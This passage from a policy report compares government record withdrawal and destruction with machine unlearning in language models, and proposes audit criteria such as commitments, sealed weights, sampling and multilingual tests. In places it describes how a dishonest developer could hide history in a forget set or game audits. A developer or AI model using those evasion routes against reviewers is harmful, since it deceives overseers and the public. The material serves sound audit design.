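The Center for Effective Government concluded from the audit that more than 8,500 of the 25,000 records, or about a third, should not have been withdrawn. That estimate is probably too high. The audit's sample included every FEMA record but only about one in 44 of the Air Force's, so the last row of percentages describes only the sample. Weighting each group by its size gives about 71% appropriate, 17% questionable and 12% inappropriate. That makes roughly 2,600 inappropriate withdrawals and 3,800 questionable ones among the 22,053.

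About half of the 24% also concerned procedure, most clearly in the case of FEMA's records. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, archivists at the Eisenhower Library looked for open records that might help terrorists and noticed some that might still contain secrets. FEMA had approved the release of these records in 1994, and in 2002 nobody was allowed to reclassify a properly released record. The auditors therefore marked all 134 as inappropriate, even if their contents met the standard for secrecy. So the group with the worst score may have included some real hazards.

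The auditors were lenient in other ways. They accepted the withdrawal of a whole document if it contained one sensitive word. About 45% of the withdrawals they accepted in the CIA's online group qualified only because a CIA official's name was on the list of people who had received a copy. Often somebody had written the name by hand in the margin of a document that was never secret. The auditors also complained that agencies considered whether they could keep a record secret but seldom whether they should. Some of the information had already been published, and withdrawing it only drew attention to it.

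Later decisions about the Kennedy Library's records show how much discretion the standard leaves. The auditors approved 98% of the withdrawals they sampled there. But by the time of the audit, the agencies responsible for the information had ruled on 466 of the 816 records and returned 423 of those to the public, in whole or in part. Both judgments can be right, since an agency may black out one line and release the rest, or release information it could lawfully keep secret.

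The auditors also found that the CIA had removed harmless records as cover. In its first pass through the State Department files, the agency selected a group of records and proposed to withhold less than 1% of them in full and 68% in part, and to release the other 32%. It eventually withheld all of them, along with an equally large group of unclassified records, so that nobody could infer what it was protecting from what was missing. This may have been a sincere security measure. A developer worried about weapons knowledge could pad a forget set for the same reason, and an auditor who found harmless history in it would have to determine whether the developer meant to erase that history or had included it only as padding.

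Researchers using the archives had little way to learn of this. The National Archives had signed secret agreements with the CIA in 2001 and the Air Force in 2002 about how the rechecks would work. Archivists replaced each withdrawn record with a notice, but it often had too little information for a researcher to tell whether the record was worth requesting. The notice gave the date when archivists processed the box, which could be years after the agency's decision.

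The sampling behind these percentages was also imperfect. The auditors planned to sample 42 boxes of State Department files but could get only 27. When an Air Force box was missing, they took the next relevant one on the shelf. They also lacked classification guides for many of the agencies whose information they had to judge, so they relied on experience.

A more basic limit is that the auditors tested each record against the government's own rules. Withdrawing a document that described an abuse could pass the test if the document also named a living source. The auditors could tell whether an agency had a valid security reason to withdraw a record, but not whether that was its real reason. Even so, they showed that people with access to the removed material can read a sample, apply a written standard and publish the error rate without revealing the secrets.

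The agencies agreed to interim rules after the audit. They must tell the public whenever they withdraw records and say how many, and each notice must identify the record and the reason as precisely as possible. *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* (2006) lists the later withdrawals by quarter and agency.

### A safety withdrawal that looked like a cover-up

*A 'legacy of suspicion'* (Banton, 2023) describes how the British colonial files became unavailable again in 2022. In February, staff at the UK National Archives found stickers warning of a poisonous insecticide while preparing some of the files for scanning. By April the archives had withdrawn the whole series. The catalog still described the series as open, and a researcher with a booking was told only that staff needed to carry out a "condition assessment". A doctoral student who had traveled from the United States in June learned about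 the insecticide after demanding to see a senior manager.

Some researchers suspected a political motive for the withdrawal, which was reasonable given the history of these files. The archives added to the suspicion by refusing information requests on the ground that disclosure might inhibit frank advice. The archives published an explanation that summer and released the internal papers between November and the following January. Banton found nothing in the papers to suggest any reason other than health. The National Archives confirmed in *Access reinstated for FCO 141 Record Series* that tests had found pesticides, and announced that readers could see the files again from October 11.

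An auditor of language models should expect false alarms like this one. The reason for the removal was genuine, but the removal was sudden, it covered exactly the records a government might want to hide, and the officials responsible were evasive. Internal papers written at the time confirmed the reason, and could have done so months earlier.

### Security as the stated reason

Officials gave security as a reason in South Africa and the United States, and as one of several in the British colonies. This was often partly true, since informers can die if their names come out, and most of the American withdrawals met the standard for secrecy. But officials gave the same reason for very different conduct. All the withdrawals in the audit were for classification, yet the share auditors found appropriate ranged from 0% to 98%, or from 50% to 98% if FEMA's procedural failure is excluded.

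The British telegram is unusual because it openly listed avoiding embarrassment as a reason. South Africa's Cabinet disclaimed that motive in its guidelines, but the intelligence service included it in its internal guidelines. A censor who expects an audit is more likely to disclaim the motive, as the Cabinet did, so an auditor would want to see the working instructions as well as the published policy.

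The audit results also depended on who reviewed the records. The Kennedy Library's archivists, who had the best score, went through one batch of 405 records a second time to pick out the least sensitive, and left about half of the batch on the shelves. The auditors found that agencies were more likely to withdraw a record wrongly when the supposedly secret information belonged to another agency. Reviewers may be too cautious when they don't understand the information and someone else will have to justify the decision.

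### The destruction nobody knows about

All of these cases came to light because the people responsible failed to hide them completely. A clerk kept a list, a budget file was stored in the wrong building, an archivist leaked a circular, or a historian remembered what had been on a shelf. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission asked how it could learn that a record had existed if officials had destroyed both it and every document that mentioned it.

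Documented cases make record destruction look clumsier than it is, because careless purges are more likely to be discovered. Suppose officials carry out 100 purges, half thorough and half careless, and outsiders discover 10% of the thorough ones and 80% of the careless ones. Historians would then know of 5 thorough purges and 40 careless ones. They might conclude that almost nine in ten purges are careless, when the true share is half.

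An official watchdog can also miss deliberate destruction. Between 1960 and 1989, South Africa's archives service investigated many reports of unauthorized destruction, blamed most cases on fire, flood or negligence, and never found a sinister motive. During the same years, the security agencies were routinely destroying records without its knowledge. In 1992 the foreign ministry asked permission to destroy some files on special projects, and the director of the archives service told it to hand them over instead. The ministry withdrew the request and said the folders were empty. Junior archivists asked for an investigation, but the director refused.

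A historian writing for Carleton University says there is also no way to know how many colonial files were destroyed, so the 20,000 surviving files are an unknown fraction of the total. They are also a biased sample, because officials chose which files to ship and which to burn.

The famous cases also create an opposite bias by making destruction look more sinister than it usually is, because routine, justified destruction seldom leads to a court case or a commission. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office says in *FCO Records* that it normally keeps only about 40% of a series of files and destroys the rest. South Africa's archivists estimated that they preserved about 15% of state records under their approved policies. Apartheid may have influenced those choices too, but the commission couldn't examine the more than 4,000 permissions involved.

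The American auditors could estimate an error rate only because the withdrawn records still existed. Once a furnace has burned 44 tons of files, nobody can sample them to check how many named informers and how many described torture. Investigators have to rely on lists, on the orders, and on copies that officials missed or could not reach. According to an essay on OUPblog, traces of British colonial violence survive in a wide range of other archives, including letters in which soldiers told relatives about brutality. The letters show that many people knew of the violence, but a soldier writing home could seldom have known who had approved it.

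## What archival ethics and law require before a record is destroyed

Archivists approve the destruction of far more records than they keep. According to the European Archives Group's *Guidance on data protection for archive services* (2018), only a very small percentage of the documents that governments and private bodies produce ends up in an archive. The Society of American Archivists' *SAA Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics* cites the cost of long-term preservation as a reason for this. An older code from the US National Archives, reproduced in *Preservation and Archives Professionals*, requires archivists to be as diligent in disposing of records without lasting value as in keeping the others.

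A purge and a routine disposal can leave the same gap in an archive. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out who judged the records worthless before they were destroyed, and whether outsiders had a chance to object.

### How an agency gets permission to destroy records

Archivists call the judgment about a record's lasting value *appraisal*. The results go into a *retention schedule*, which lists types of record, how long an office must keep each type, and what happens to it afterwards. The schedule becomes the disposal authority once the responsible body approves it. A *destruction log* records what staff destroyed, when, and under which authority.

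US federal agencies may not destroy records without the approval of the Archivist of the United States. *Records Schedules; Availability and Request for Comments* (2026), a notice the National Archives and Records Administration published on April 21, describes the approval process. The agency's records managers draft a schedule with a full description of the records. The National Archives posts it online with an appraisal memorandum, and the public has 45 days to comment. Staff consider the comments and may change the schedule. The Archivist then makes the final decision, taking into account the agency's own use of the records, the rights of people directly affected by the government's activities, and any historical value. Afterwards, the National Archives publishes a reply to the comments and adds the schedule to an online collection that goes back to 1973.

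The April notice listed seven schedules, including three from the Bureau of Prisons for its records on discipline, food and medication. A prisoner who claims that staff withheld medicine might need the medication records in court, so a prisoners' lawyer would want to check how long the bureau proposed to keep them. Another schedule covered the National Archives' own files on requests to destroy records.

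This procedure lets the public comment on a proposal to destroy records but not block it. It also depends on somebody reading the notice, where each entry gives little more than the name of an office and a records system.

A retention schedule may protect records mainly because it is set in advance for a whole type of record. Officials have to choose how long to keep prisoners' medication records, for example, before they know which prisoner will sue. This makes a schedule poorly suited to getting rid of one embarrassing file. An unlearning request, by contrast, usually starts from a subject that somebody already wants removed from the model, whether a toxin or a massacre.

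### What archivists may not destroy

The International Council on Archives adopted its *Code of Ethics for Archivists* (1996), and many of its members have since adopted it in full or in part. Under the code, archivists should choose what to keep or destroy mainly "to save essential testimony" of what a person or institution did. They should refuse to tamper with evidence to hide or misrepresent what happened, whoever asks them to. They should also keep a permanent record of all archival work, which would include destruction, although the code doesn't mention it by name. The American code explicitly forbids archivists to willfully destroy records to conceal facts or distort evidence.

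Like the definition of historical erasure, these bans on concealment depend on motive, which is hard to prove. Other rules depend on what the records contain. Under the May 2016 draft of the International Council on Archives' *Basic Principles on the Role of Archivists and Records Managers*, archivists should prevent the destruction of records that are likely to contain evidence of human rights violations. They can presume that such evidence exists without having read it, for example when the files come from a dictatorship's secret police. In each appraisal, they should also consider whether the records could help identify perpetrators, establish what happened to missing people or support a claim for compensation. The Council endorsed the principles that September, but only as a working document.

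Much of the draft relies on the United Nations' principles against impunity, which Orentlicher revised in *Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights* (2005). Under Principle 14, governments should use technical measures and penalties to stop anyone from removing, destroying, concealing or falsifying archives, especially when the aim is to protect perpetrators. Principle 3 is broader, treating a people's knowledge of the history of its oppression as part of its heritage and requiring the state both to preserve the evidence and to "facilitate knowledge of those violations".

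A ministry could violate Principle 3 by having a developer make a model deny a massacre, even if it left every document about the massacre untouched in its archive. A health agency that asks for pathogen instructions to be removed breaches no comparable duty, because these principles give nobody a right to know how to make a pathogen spread. The principles therefore distinguish the two requests by their content, which no unlearning method does.

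The UN principles are guidelines for governments and don't bind an AI company. Chemin (2026), in *Why the ICA Human Rights Principles Still Matter in 2026*, argues that the archivists' principles now have a wider audience, including private-sector employees who don't think of themselves as archivists. Chemin also describes these principles as a normative framework rather than a technical manual. An engineer could cite them as a reason to refuse the ministry's request, but they don't include a procedure for reviewing it.

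### Closing a file instead of destroying it

Archives hold plenty of material that could hurt someone, and they usually restrict access to it. Under the *Code of Ethics for Archivists*, archivists should protect privacy and national security "without destroying information". The European Archives Group likewise distinguishes storing personal data from giving access to it. Italy keeps records closed for 40 years if they reveal a person's political opinions, 70 if they concern health or sex life, and 100 if they could identify a mother who gave birth anonymously. Romania keeps documents about a person's private life closed until 40 years after their death.

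These periods protect privacy and were not written with weapons in mind. The closest parallel to hazardous knowledge is in the revised American code. *Proposed Revisions to SAA's Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics* (Riley, Vaden and colleagues, 2025) added a warning that access to some specialized knowledge can cause "irreparable harm". The warning concerns material that communities regard as culturally sensitive, but a safety team reasons in a similar way, because the harm comes from sharing the knowledge itself. Under the code, archivists should stop people copying or distributing such material without the community's permission. They should also start from a presumption of openness and, as before, document why and for how long they restrict access.

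The UN's Principle 16 also limits secrecy. A government may use national security to keep archives from a court or inquiry only in exceptional circumstances. The law must provide for the restriction, the government must show it is necessary, and an independent judge must be able to review it. The International Council on Archives also quotes a stricter rule from the Tshwane Principles, a set of standards on national security and the right to information. Under that rule, governments may never withhold information about gross human rights violations on national security grounds.

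An inquiry into a state's anthrax program would test both rules, because it mixes details of the delivery system with the names of officials. An archivist could black out the technical details and release the names. A developer would similarly have to include only the sentences on delivery in the forget set. The unlearning experiments suggest that this might still damage the model's recall of the names.

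A developer can also do something close to closing a file by keeping the original model for approved users, as Li and colleagues suggest, and releasing a version without the pathogen instructions. If the public can download that version's weights, only true removal will keep the instructions from them as a closed file would. The comparison with a closed file no longer holds if the developer also deletes the original or never sets a date for reviewing the decision.

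### The case for erasure

Individuals may also have a right to make an organization erase their personal data. Article 17 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, grants this right on any of six grounds. For example, the organization may no longer need the data for its original purpose, the person may have withdrawn consent when there is no other legal basis for processing the data, or the processing may have been unlawful.

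The case for applying this right to language models is strong. A survivor named in an inquiry, or a man it wrongly accused, may have lived quietly for decades because finding the name meant visiting an archive and asking for the right box. A chatbot could give that name to a neighbor in seconds, perhaps with invented details, though the survivor never agreed to this. Removing the name from the model leaves the archival record intact, so historians can still use it.

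It is less obvious what a developer would have to erase, since a model has no entry to delete. But Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues note in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2024) that researchers have recovered accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early language model. They also report that the European Data Protection Board has concluded that a model trained on personal data can't always count as anonymous, and that the Board lists unlearning among the measures that can keep such data out of a model's answers.

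Brännvall and colleagues propose that a model has forgotten a piece of data when nobody can do better than guess whether the data was used in training. This standard could protect a private phone number that appears once, but it would do little for a retired officer named in hundreds of newspaper reports, since a model could forget any one report and still name him.

Article 17 doesn't apply to the extent that an organization needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It also doesn't apply to archiving in the public interest or historical research if erasure would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it. Such archiving may cover, for example, political behavior under totalitarian regimes, genocide and war crimes, according to Recital 158 in the European Union's *GDPR Recitals* (2016).

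Suppose the retired officer asks both a state archive and an AI company to erase his name from accounts of a massacre. The archive can probably refuse, because the law requires it to preserve records of public interest. The European Archives Group stresses that the archiving exemption depends on the institution's mission, not the subject of its records. An AI company normally has no legal duty to preserve records, so it would probably have to rely on the exemptions for freedom of information or historical research. The company could therefore lawfully remove the officer's name from its model even if the archive lawfully keeps it.

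This right is still much narrower than the one a propaganda ministry would need. It covers personal data about living people, although member states may also protect the dead. A massacre is not personal data, so nobody can use Article 17 to erase the event itself. But the men who fired may still be alive, and their erasure requests could distort the account. If developers granted them all, a model might be able to name the victims but none of the shooters.

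Under Principle 17 of the UN principles, the officer could instead challenge what a state archive holds about them. The archive would then have to add a cross-reference to the challenge and produce both documents whenever someone asks for the original. This protects the officer from a false accusation and keeps the original available in case the accusation is true.

Privacy may not remain the only legal reason to demand unlearning. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, examine how unlearning could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. They see several possible uses, but researchers and policymakers would first have to resolve legal ambiguities and technical gaps.

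### The case for remembering

In *The Right to Be Remembered*, Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025) argue for reversing the GDPR's priorities for large AI models, because they think society's interest in a complete and truthful record generally outweighs an individual's claim to erasure. They regard collective memory as a public good, partly because it preserves evidence of wrongdoing, and they compare unlearning to a "lobotomy". They argue that a search engine lists sources a user can compare, while a chatbot gives a single fluent answer that hides whatever is missing. In their view, this gives a few companies great influence over what people remember, and people who left few digital traces are forgotten first.

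The argument is most persuasive when many requests add up. Removing one officer's name does little harm to anyone's understanding of a war, but after thousands of such removals, a model may have large gaps that nobody planned and its users can't locate. Each person who asks gets the whole benefit of a removal, while everyone else bears the loss, including people not yet born, who can't object.

The paper's evidence is weaker than its conclusion. Zhavoronkov and colleagues cite a study of 496,665 biomedical articles, of which only about 40% had a digital identifier. The share was close to zero for countries such as Russia, Ukraine and Thailand. This shows unequal access to digital identifiers, but an article without one can still be in a model's training data. The comparison to a lobotomy is also exaggerated, because the damage from unlearning varies greatly with the method and the target.

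A more serious problem is that some truthful records endanger people. Under the UN's Principle 10, an inquiry must protect the identity of a witness who testified in return for a promise of confidentiality. Even these principles, which exist to establish the truth about atrocities, don't put a complete public record above a witness's safety. Zhavoronkov and colleagues also want models to absorb the entire digital legacy of people who have died, whereas archivists keep a small selection and restrict access to part of it.

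Their priority is easier to defend for what people did with public power. The order an officer gave in the square belongs to the history of the massacre, but his later medical records don't. The GDPR's exceptions already allow for that distinction, so accepting it doesn't require a new right that overrides the old one.

### How far a model resembles an archive

Most of these rules concern documents, and a model contains none. The UN principles define archives as collections of documents, and if a developer makes a model unlearn a commission's report, the report itself remains in the archive. In Floridi's terms, the developer has deleted information from the model, but for society as a whole the result is closer to blocking access to it.

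Even before any unlearning, a model also lacks the traceable sources that make an archive trustworthy. Lo (2026), in *Memory Without Origin*, argues that archivists' main job is to maintain the connection between records and their origins, so that readers can check and dispute the records. Training breaks this connection. A model might correctly state that a community lost its land in 1887, but nobody could trace the statement to a particular document. Lo prefers systems that look up documents when a user asks a question, because they can cite each source and an archive can later withdraw a document.

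Lo treats giving a collection to a developer for training as irreversible, because the archive can't take it back out of the weights. Unlearning could make it partly reversible. If a community withdrew its consent for the use of its oral histories, an archive might ask the developer to unlearn them. The request would be legitimate even though the forget set would consist entirely of historical testimony. It differs from the ministry's request because it comes from the people who gave the testimony, but a ministry might claim to speak for them.

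A model looks more like an archive's catalog or reference desk than its shelves. In *Shall androids dream of genocides?*, Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues (2023) note that search engines find and rank sources about atrocities, while generative AI writes the account itself. In their example, ChatGPT took a few seconds to explain in 500 characters what happened at the Nazi camp at Sobibor. They think this could help more people learn about atrocities, but they worry that users can't see which sources an account came from.

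If a student relies on such answers and a model denies that a massacre took place, the student has no reason to look for the file. The International Council on Archives describes a similar pressure on archivists, who may be told to leave records out of their catalogs. The documents survive in both cases, but hardly anyone will ask for them. The harm depends on how many people learn history mainly from models. Zhavoronkov and colleagues say that people have begun to rely on models for information but give no figures, and Makhortykh and colleagues call the long-term effects uncertain.

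Models can also change more abruptly than libraries. When a publisher revises a textbook, old copies stay on shelves. A company that offers a model only through its own website can replace it overnight and withdraw the earlier version. Users who suspect that its account of a massacre has changed then can't check it against the earlier version. Downloadable models reduce this risk because other people keep copies.

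The earlier version of the model would be weak evidence about the massacre, since nobody can trace its statements to their sources, but it is excellent evidence of what the company changed. The forget set and the messages in which managers approved it are even better evidence of the change. These are ordinary business records, so archival standards apply to them without any analogy between models and archives.

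### The duties that carry over

A developer can't take on every archival duty. It can't preserve the origin of each fact in a model, and it has no obligation to make every document's contents public. Whoever holds a hospital's admission figures from the week of the massacre has the duty to preserve them.

The ban on concealment still applies to language models, because it protects readers as well as records. A model that falsely denies a massacre misleads them even if every document survives. Appraisal applies too, with the added question of where else people can find the information. Removing one of a thousand accounts of a famous massacre from a model does the public little harm. But if a village shooting appears in only one report, which is no longer online, the model may be the only place where most people could come across it.

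To give public notice, the US National Archives publishes descriptions of records, not the records themselves. A developer could do the same, for example by announcing that it plans to remove methods for making a certain family of viruses more transmissible. Publishing the forget set itself would spread the information the developer wants to remove. But a dishonest developer could describe accounts of a massacre as "extremist material", so someone independent would need to compare the description with the forget set.

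The duty to keep a permanent record applies almost unchanged to language models. Lo thinks it is feasible with current technology to log which collections entered a model's training data, and a list of what a developer later removed should be no harder to keep. Following the preference for closing files rather than destroying them, the developer would keep the earlier weights, restrict access to them, state the reason, and set a date to reconsider the restriction.

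Users should also know that something is missing. The *Code of Ethics for Archivists* requires archivists to tell a reader when they have temporarily removed restricted documents from a file. The equivalent for a model would be to say that its developer has removed information on the subject. This would do little harm to a safety team's work, because attackers already know that instructions for making a pathogen exist. But it would defeat most of a ministry's purpose in erasing a massacre, because a student who had never heard of the massacre would learn that there was something to look for.

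## Safeguards and audit criteria for unlearning

Current AI law offers little guidance to a developer that wants to take on the archival duties of public notice, permanent records and warnings to readers. The most relevant rule, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. A company can comply without mentioning what it kept out of the model or removed later.

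### What developers have to disclose

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a form in which companies must name their large public datasets, describe their other sources and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. One section covers removal, but only of content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Companies describe those measures in general terms and don't have to explain how they select data for other reasons. A developer could therefore leave out a journal article on how viruses spread or a witness's account of a massacre, both of which are legal, without reporting the omission.

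The form has no field for unlearning. A company must update its summary after training the model on additional data, but a forget set often comes from the original training data and so might not count as additional. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether the company used particular works. Meanwhile, EU law gives companies a reason to remove knowledge. Marino and colleagues list unlearning among the ways a developer could meet its duty to reduce the systemic risks of its most powerful models.

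Companies were slow to publish even these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by January 12, 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 in August, just after enforcement began. The lab mostly graded them C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. No company had named the websites it crawled, so nobody could check whether a particular newspaper was missing. Only one Chinese company, MiniMax, had published a summary. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

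Regulators have stronger powers than the public. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that from August 2 the AI Office could examine models and restrict their access to the market. Later that month, according to Mondaq (2026), the office asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their security practices. In the United States, Forkast gives August 1 as the deadline for a White House framework under Executive Order 14409. The deadline alone doesn't show whether the framework includes questions for developers about removed knowledge.

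Some developers voluntarily disclose that they filter training data. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, which says the company filtered harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Anthropic has described experiments in which a classifier found and removed information about weapons of mass destruction before training. But *Deep Ignorance* (2025) observes that developers who said they filtered their data did not describe their methods, how much they removed or exactly how the filtering affected the model.

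Moonshot came closer to that standard with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security-related data at two later stages of training and compared the result with a version trained without the removal. The test gave each model source code, a hint and three attempts to break into software with a recently disclosed flaw. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81.0%, so the failure rate doubled. Outsiders can't check these figures because the test is internal. Maier also notes that the announcement gave no general information about training data, so readers couldn't tell from it whether Moonshot had left out any history.

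### Eight criteria

The following list is this report's proposal, based on the evidence about unlearning, record destruction and archival practice. No regulator or standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The requester states in writing what the developer should remove, what it should keep, and why.
2. Reviewers test whether the content would give someone a real ability to cause harm.
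3. A body other than the requester approves the removal.
4. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the forget set before unlearning starts.
5. Independent custodians keep the forget set and the earlier weights under seal.
6. The developer publishes the topics it removed, and the model mentions the removal when a user asks about them.
7. Outsiders test the model before and after on adjacent knowledge and contested historical events, in several languages.
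8. Reviewers sample the forget set, hear appeals and reconsider the removal by a fixed date.

### Scope, harm and approval

A health agency might ask a developer to remove laboratory methods that make influenza spread more easily between mammals, and to keep vaccine research, the history of outbreaks and the findings of official inquiries. Stating what to keep matters as much as stating what to remove, because a developer can interpret a vague target too narrowly or too broadly. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with a request to remove "Spiderman". The developer could delete only the copyrighted pictures it finds and miss pictures of people in Halloween costumes, or it could delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue. A request to remove "harmful material about the disturbances" would similarly let a developer decide how much of the history of a massacre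 to delete.

A written reason doesn't prove that the requester is sincere, as the South African Cabinet's guidelines showed. Reviewers should therefore also get the working instructions, such as the engineers' search terms and the prompts for any classifier that picked the documents. A dishonest developer could still write a respectable scope and give its engineers different instructions by word of mouth, but reviewers could at least compare the scope with the forget set.

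*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers can separate a hazard from the history around it. Its method filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, and it reduced unwanted abilities just as much with less damage to wanted ones. In the case of the anthrax inquiry, this makes it harder for developers to argue that the officials' names had to go because the same pages describe the delivery system. The evidence is about filtering, though, and unlearning may damage the names even if the forget set leaves them out.

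To test for harm, a reviewer asks what a person could do with a document that they couldn't do without it. A harmless-looking precursor can meet this criterion if the developer explains how somebody would combine it with other material. The criterion most directly separates information about a pathogen from records of a massacre, because a list of the dead doesn't help anyone kill. But it depends on expert judgment, and experts disagree about dual-use material.

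The developer can also take a group of documents out of the forget set, repeat the unlearning and measure whether the model scores any higher on dangerous tasks. If the score doesn't change, the group wasn't needed for safety. That alone would not show bad faith, since fifty redundant virology papers would give the same result as fifty witness accounts. A dishonest developer could also define harm in its own favor when choosing the test, for example by counting the ability to write an article critical of the army as "incitement". Reviewers should choose the test themselves and count as harmful only physical or technical abilities that the developer can name.

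The main evidence for separate approval comes from South Africa, where security departments approved the destruction of their own classified files. For unlearning, a panel could include a specialist in the hazard, a historian and someone who represents the people in the records. A biologist or a historian alone might not recognize both a dangerous protocol and the name of a village where soldiers shot people.

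No existing body is responsible for these reviews. The AI Office has the power to examine models but has not announced any such reviews, and Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) mentions only a report that the White House might consider an independent AI regulator. Approval also shows only that a panel agreed to what it saw. A ministry could fill the panel with its own appointees, or a developer could show it only a harmless selection from the forget set.

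### Fixing and keeping the evidence

A commitment prevents the developer from showing reviewers one forget set and using another to answer a later complaint. The simplest kind is a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single letter. For a large forget set, the developer can hash each document, repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash remains, and publish that hash with a date. To prove later that a document was among 20,000, the developer needs to reveal only that document and about fifteen other hashes. Adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it stops outsiders from testing guesses about what the set contains.

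This doesn't prove that the developer used the whole set or only that set. A developer could commit to 20,000 virology papers, unlearn them, and then unlearn accounts of the massacre in a second round. Wang and colleagues recognize a similar danger in their cryptographic system, where a dishonest developer might secretly remove data nobody asked it to remove.

Extra unlearning is easier to catch if auditors have the earlier weights, the forget set, the retain set and the settings, because they can repeat the declared unlearning and compare the result with the released model. Unlearning usually takes far less computing than the original training, so repeating it is more realistic than a zero-knowledge proof for a large model. An extra round on a massacre should leave a difference larger than ordinary hardware noise. The forging experiments suggest that swapping a single document may sometimes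 have too small an effect to notice, which is worrying for an event such as a village shooting that appears in only one report.

The American audit of withdrawn records is the best argument for custody, because it depended on files that still existed. The custodians should not all answer to the same government. Five custodians could encrypt the material and each hold one part of the key, so that opening it takes any three of them. This protects against one custodian being careless or dishonest, or losing their part.

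A developer can make custody useless by depositing weights that already lack the history and claiming they are the earlier ones. To avoid suspicion of this, it could publish hashes of the weights at regular points during training, before anyone has made a request. Auditors could then check that the deposited version is the one that existed on a given date.

### Telling users and testing the model

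A public list of removed topics lets historians object and warns users that an answer may be incomplete. The EU summaries show that vague wording can make such a list almost useless. A developer should have to state which topic it removed, from which version and on what date, and how many documents it used, not just that it "may use filtering".

Making the model mention the removal is harder. The paper on token-level filtering raises the concern that a model might need to know about something to respond to it properly, for instance by refusing. A model that no longer knows a method for altering a virus may not recognize a question about that method, and may invent an answer. The developer could train it to recognize the general topic, without the details, and reply that knowledge in this area has been removed. In a chatbot, a separate program could recognize the topic and add the notice.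 But anyone who downloads the weights can leave out that program or train the model to stop giving the notice.

A dishonest developer could enter a massacre under a misleading name in its list of unlearned topics, or leave it out and let the model deny that the massacre happened. Reading the list won't reveal an omission, so somebody has to test the model.

The unlearning experiments, including TRIAGE, show why those tests must cover adjacent knowledge as well as the target. If a safety team removes methods for altering viruses, testers should also ask about vaccines, hospital treatment and past outbreaks. They should ask about contested events even when the request has nothing to do with history. Ortu and colleagues' set of 500 disputed events is a useful start, but its coverage is uneven. It omits Turkey, for example, to avoid repeating themes such as genocide denial, so a developer could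 remove an event from Turkish history without affecting the score.

Testers also need to publish results for each event. If a developer removed one event out of 500, the average score would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, which looks like noise. But the model's answers about that event might go from nearly all right to nearly all wrong.

Testing in only one language can badly mislead an auditor. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese but 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-only test would have made it look relatively uncensored. These scores measure suppression or propaganda, not unlearning, but an auditor looking for lost history faces the same risk. An audit should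 cover the state's own language, those of the people involved, and those in which exiles and foreign reporters wrote.

Tests before and after unlearning reveal only what changed in between. If the developer filtered a massacre out of the original training data, the model will fail questions about it both times. A developer can also prepare for a public test by training the model on the test's questions while leaving out the rest of the event. Testers can make this harder by keeping some questions secret, writing new ones for each audit, and asking for open-ended accounts as well as short answers.

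### How many documents to read

Reviewers can't read every document in a large forget set closely, so they need to know what a random sample can tell them. If a share p of the documents is out of scope, the chance that n random documents include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Reviewers who want at least a 95% chance of finding an out-of-scope document in a random sample of the forget set must check at least log(0.05) / log(1 − p) documents, where p is the fraction of the set that is out of scope. If 5% of the set is out of scope, they need 59 documents. If 0.1% is out of scope, they need about 2,995.

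| Share out of scope | Random documents needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If each document takes ten minutes to read, 59 of them take about ten hours and 2,995 take about 500. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they recognize only 80% of the out-of-scope documents they read, they need to read 74 documents instead of 59 in the 5% case.

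Reviewers can easily overrate a sample in which they find no errors. *Deep Ignorance* mentions a collection of about 20,000 scientific papers relevant to biological risks, so a real forget set might be about that large. If reviewers read 59 documents from such a set and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that less than 5% of it is out of scope. But that could still leave almost 1,000 out-of-scope documents, which is more than enough to erase a model's knowledge of a massacre.

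If a ministry persuades the developer to hide 50 witness accounts in such a set of 20,000 documents, a sample of 59 has only a 14% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would need to read about 1,200 documents for a 95% chance. If the hidden material is a single document, such as the only report of a village shooting, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it, and reviewers would need to read 19,000 documents to reach 95%. Sampling can therefore detect carelessness about scope, but it is nearly useless for finding a single hidden report.

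Reviewers should use a computer to search all the documents to be unlearned for place names, dates, people and words connected with killings, trials or protests. They can then read every flagged document and a random sample of the rest. Outbreak histories and accounts of weapons programs will produce many false alarms, but these documents most need a historian's attention. A developer could evade the search by replacing names with codes, but unlearning the coded text might then not affect the model's output about the real names.

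The developer must not choose the sample. Reviewers could select the documents using a public random number drawn after the developer has published its commitment. They should also report separate error rates for each source or topic, since an overall rate can hide a small group in which every removal was wrong.

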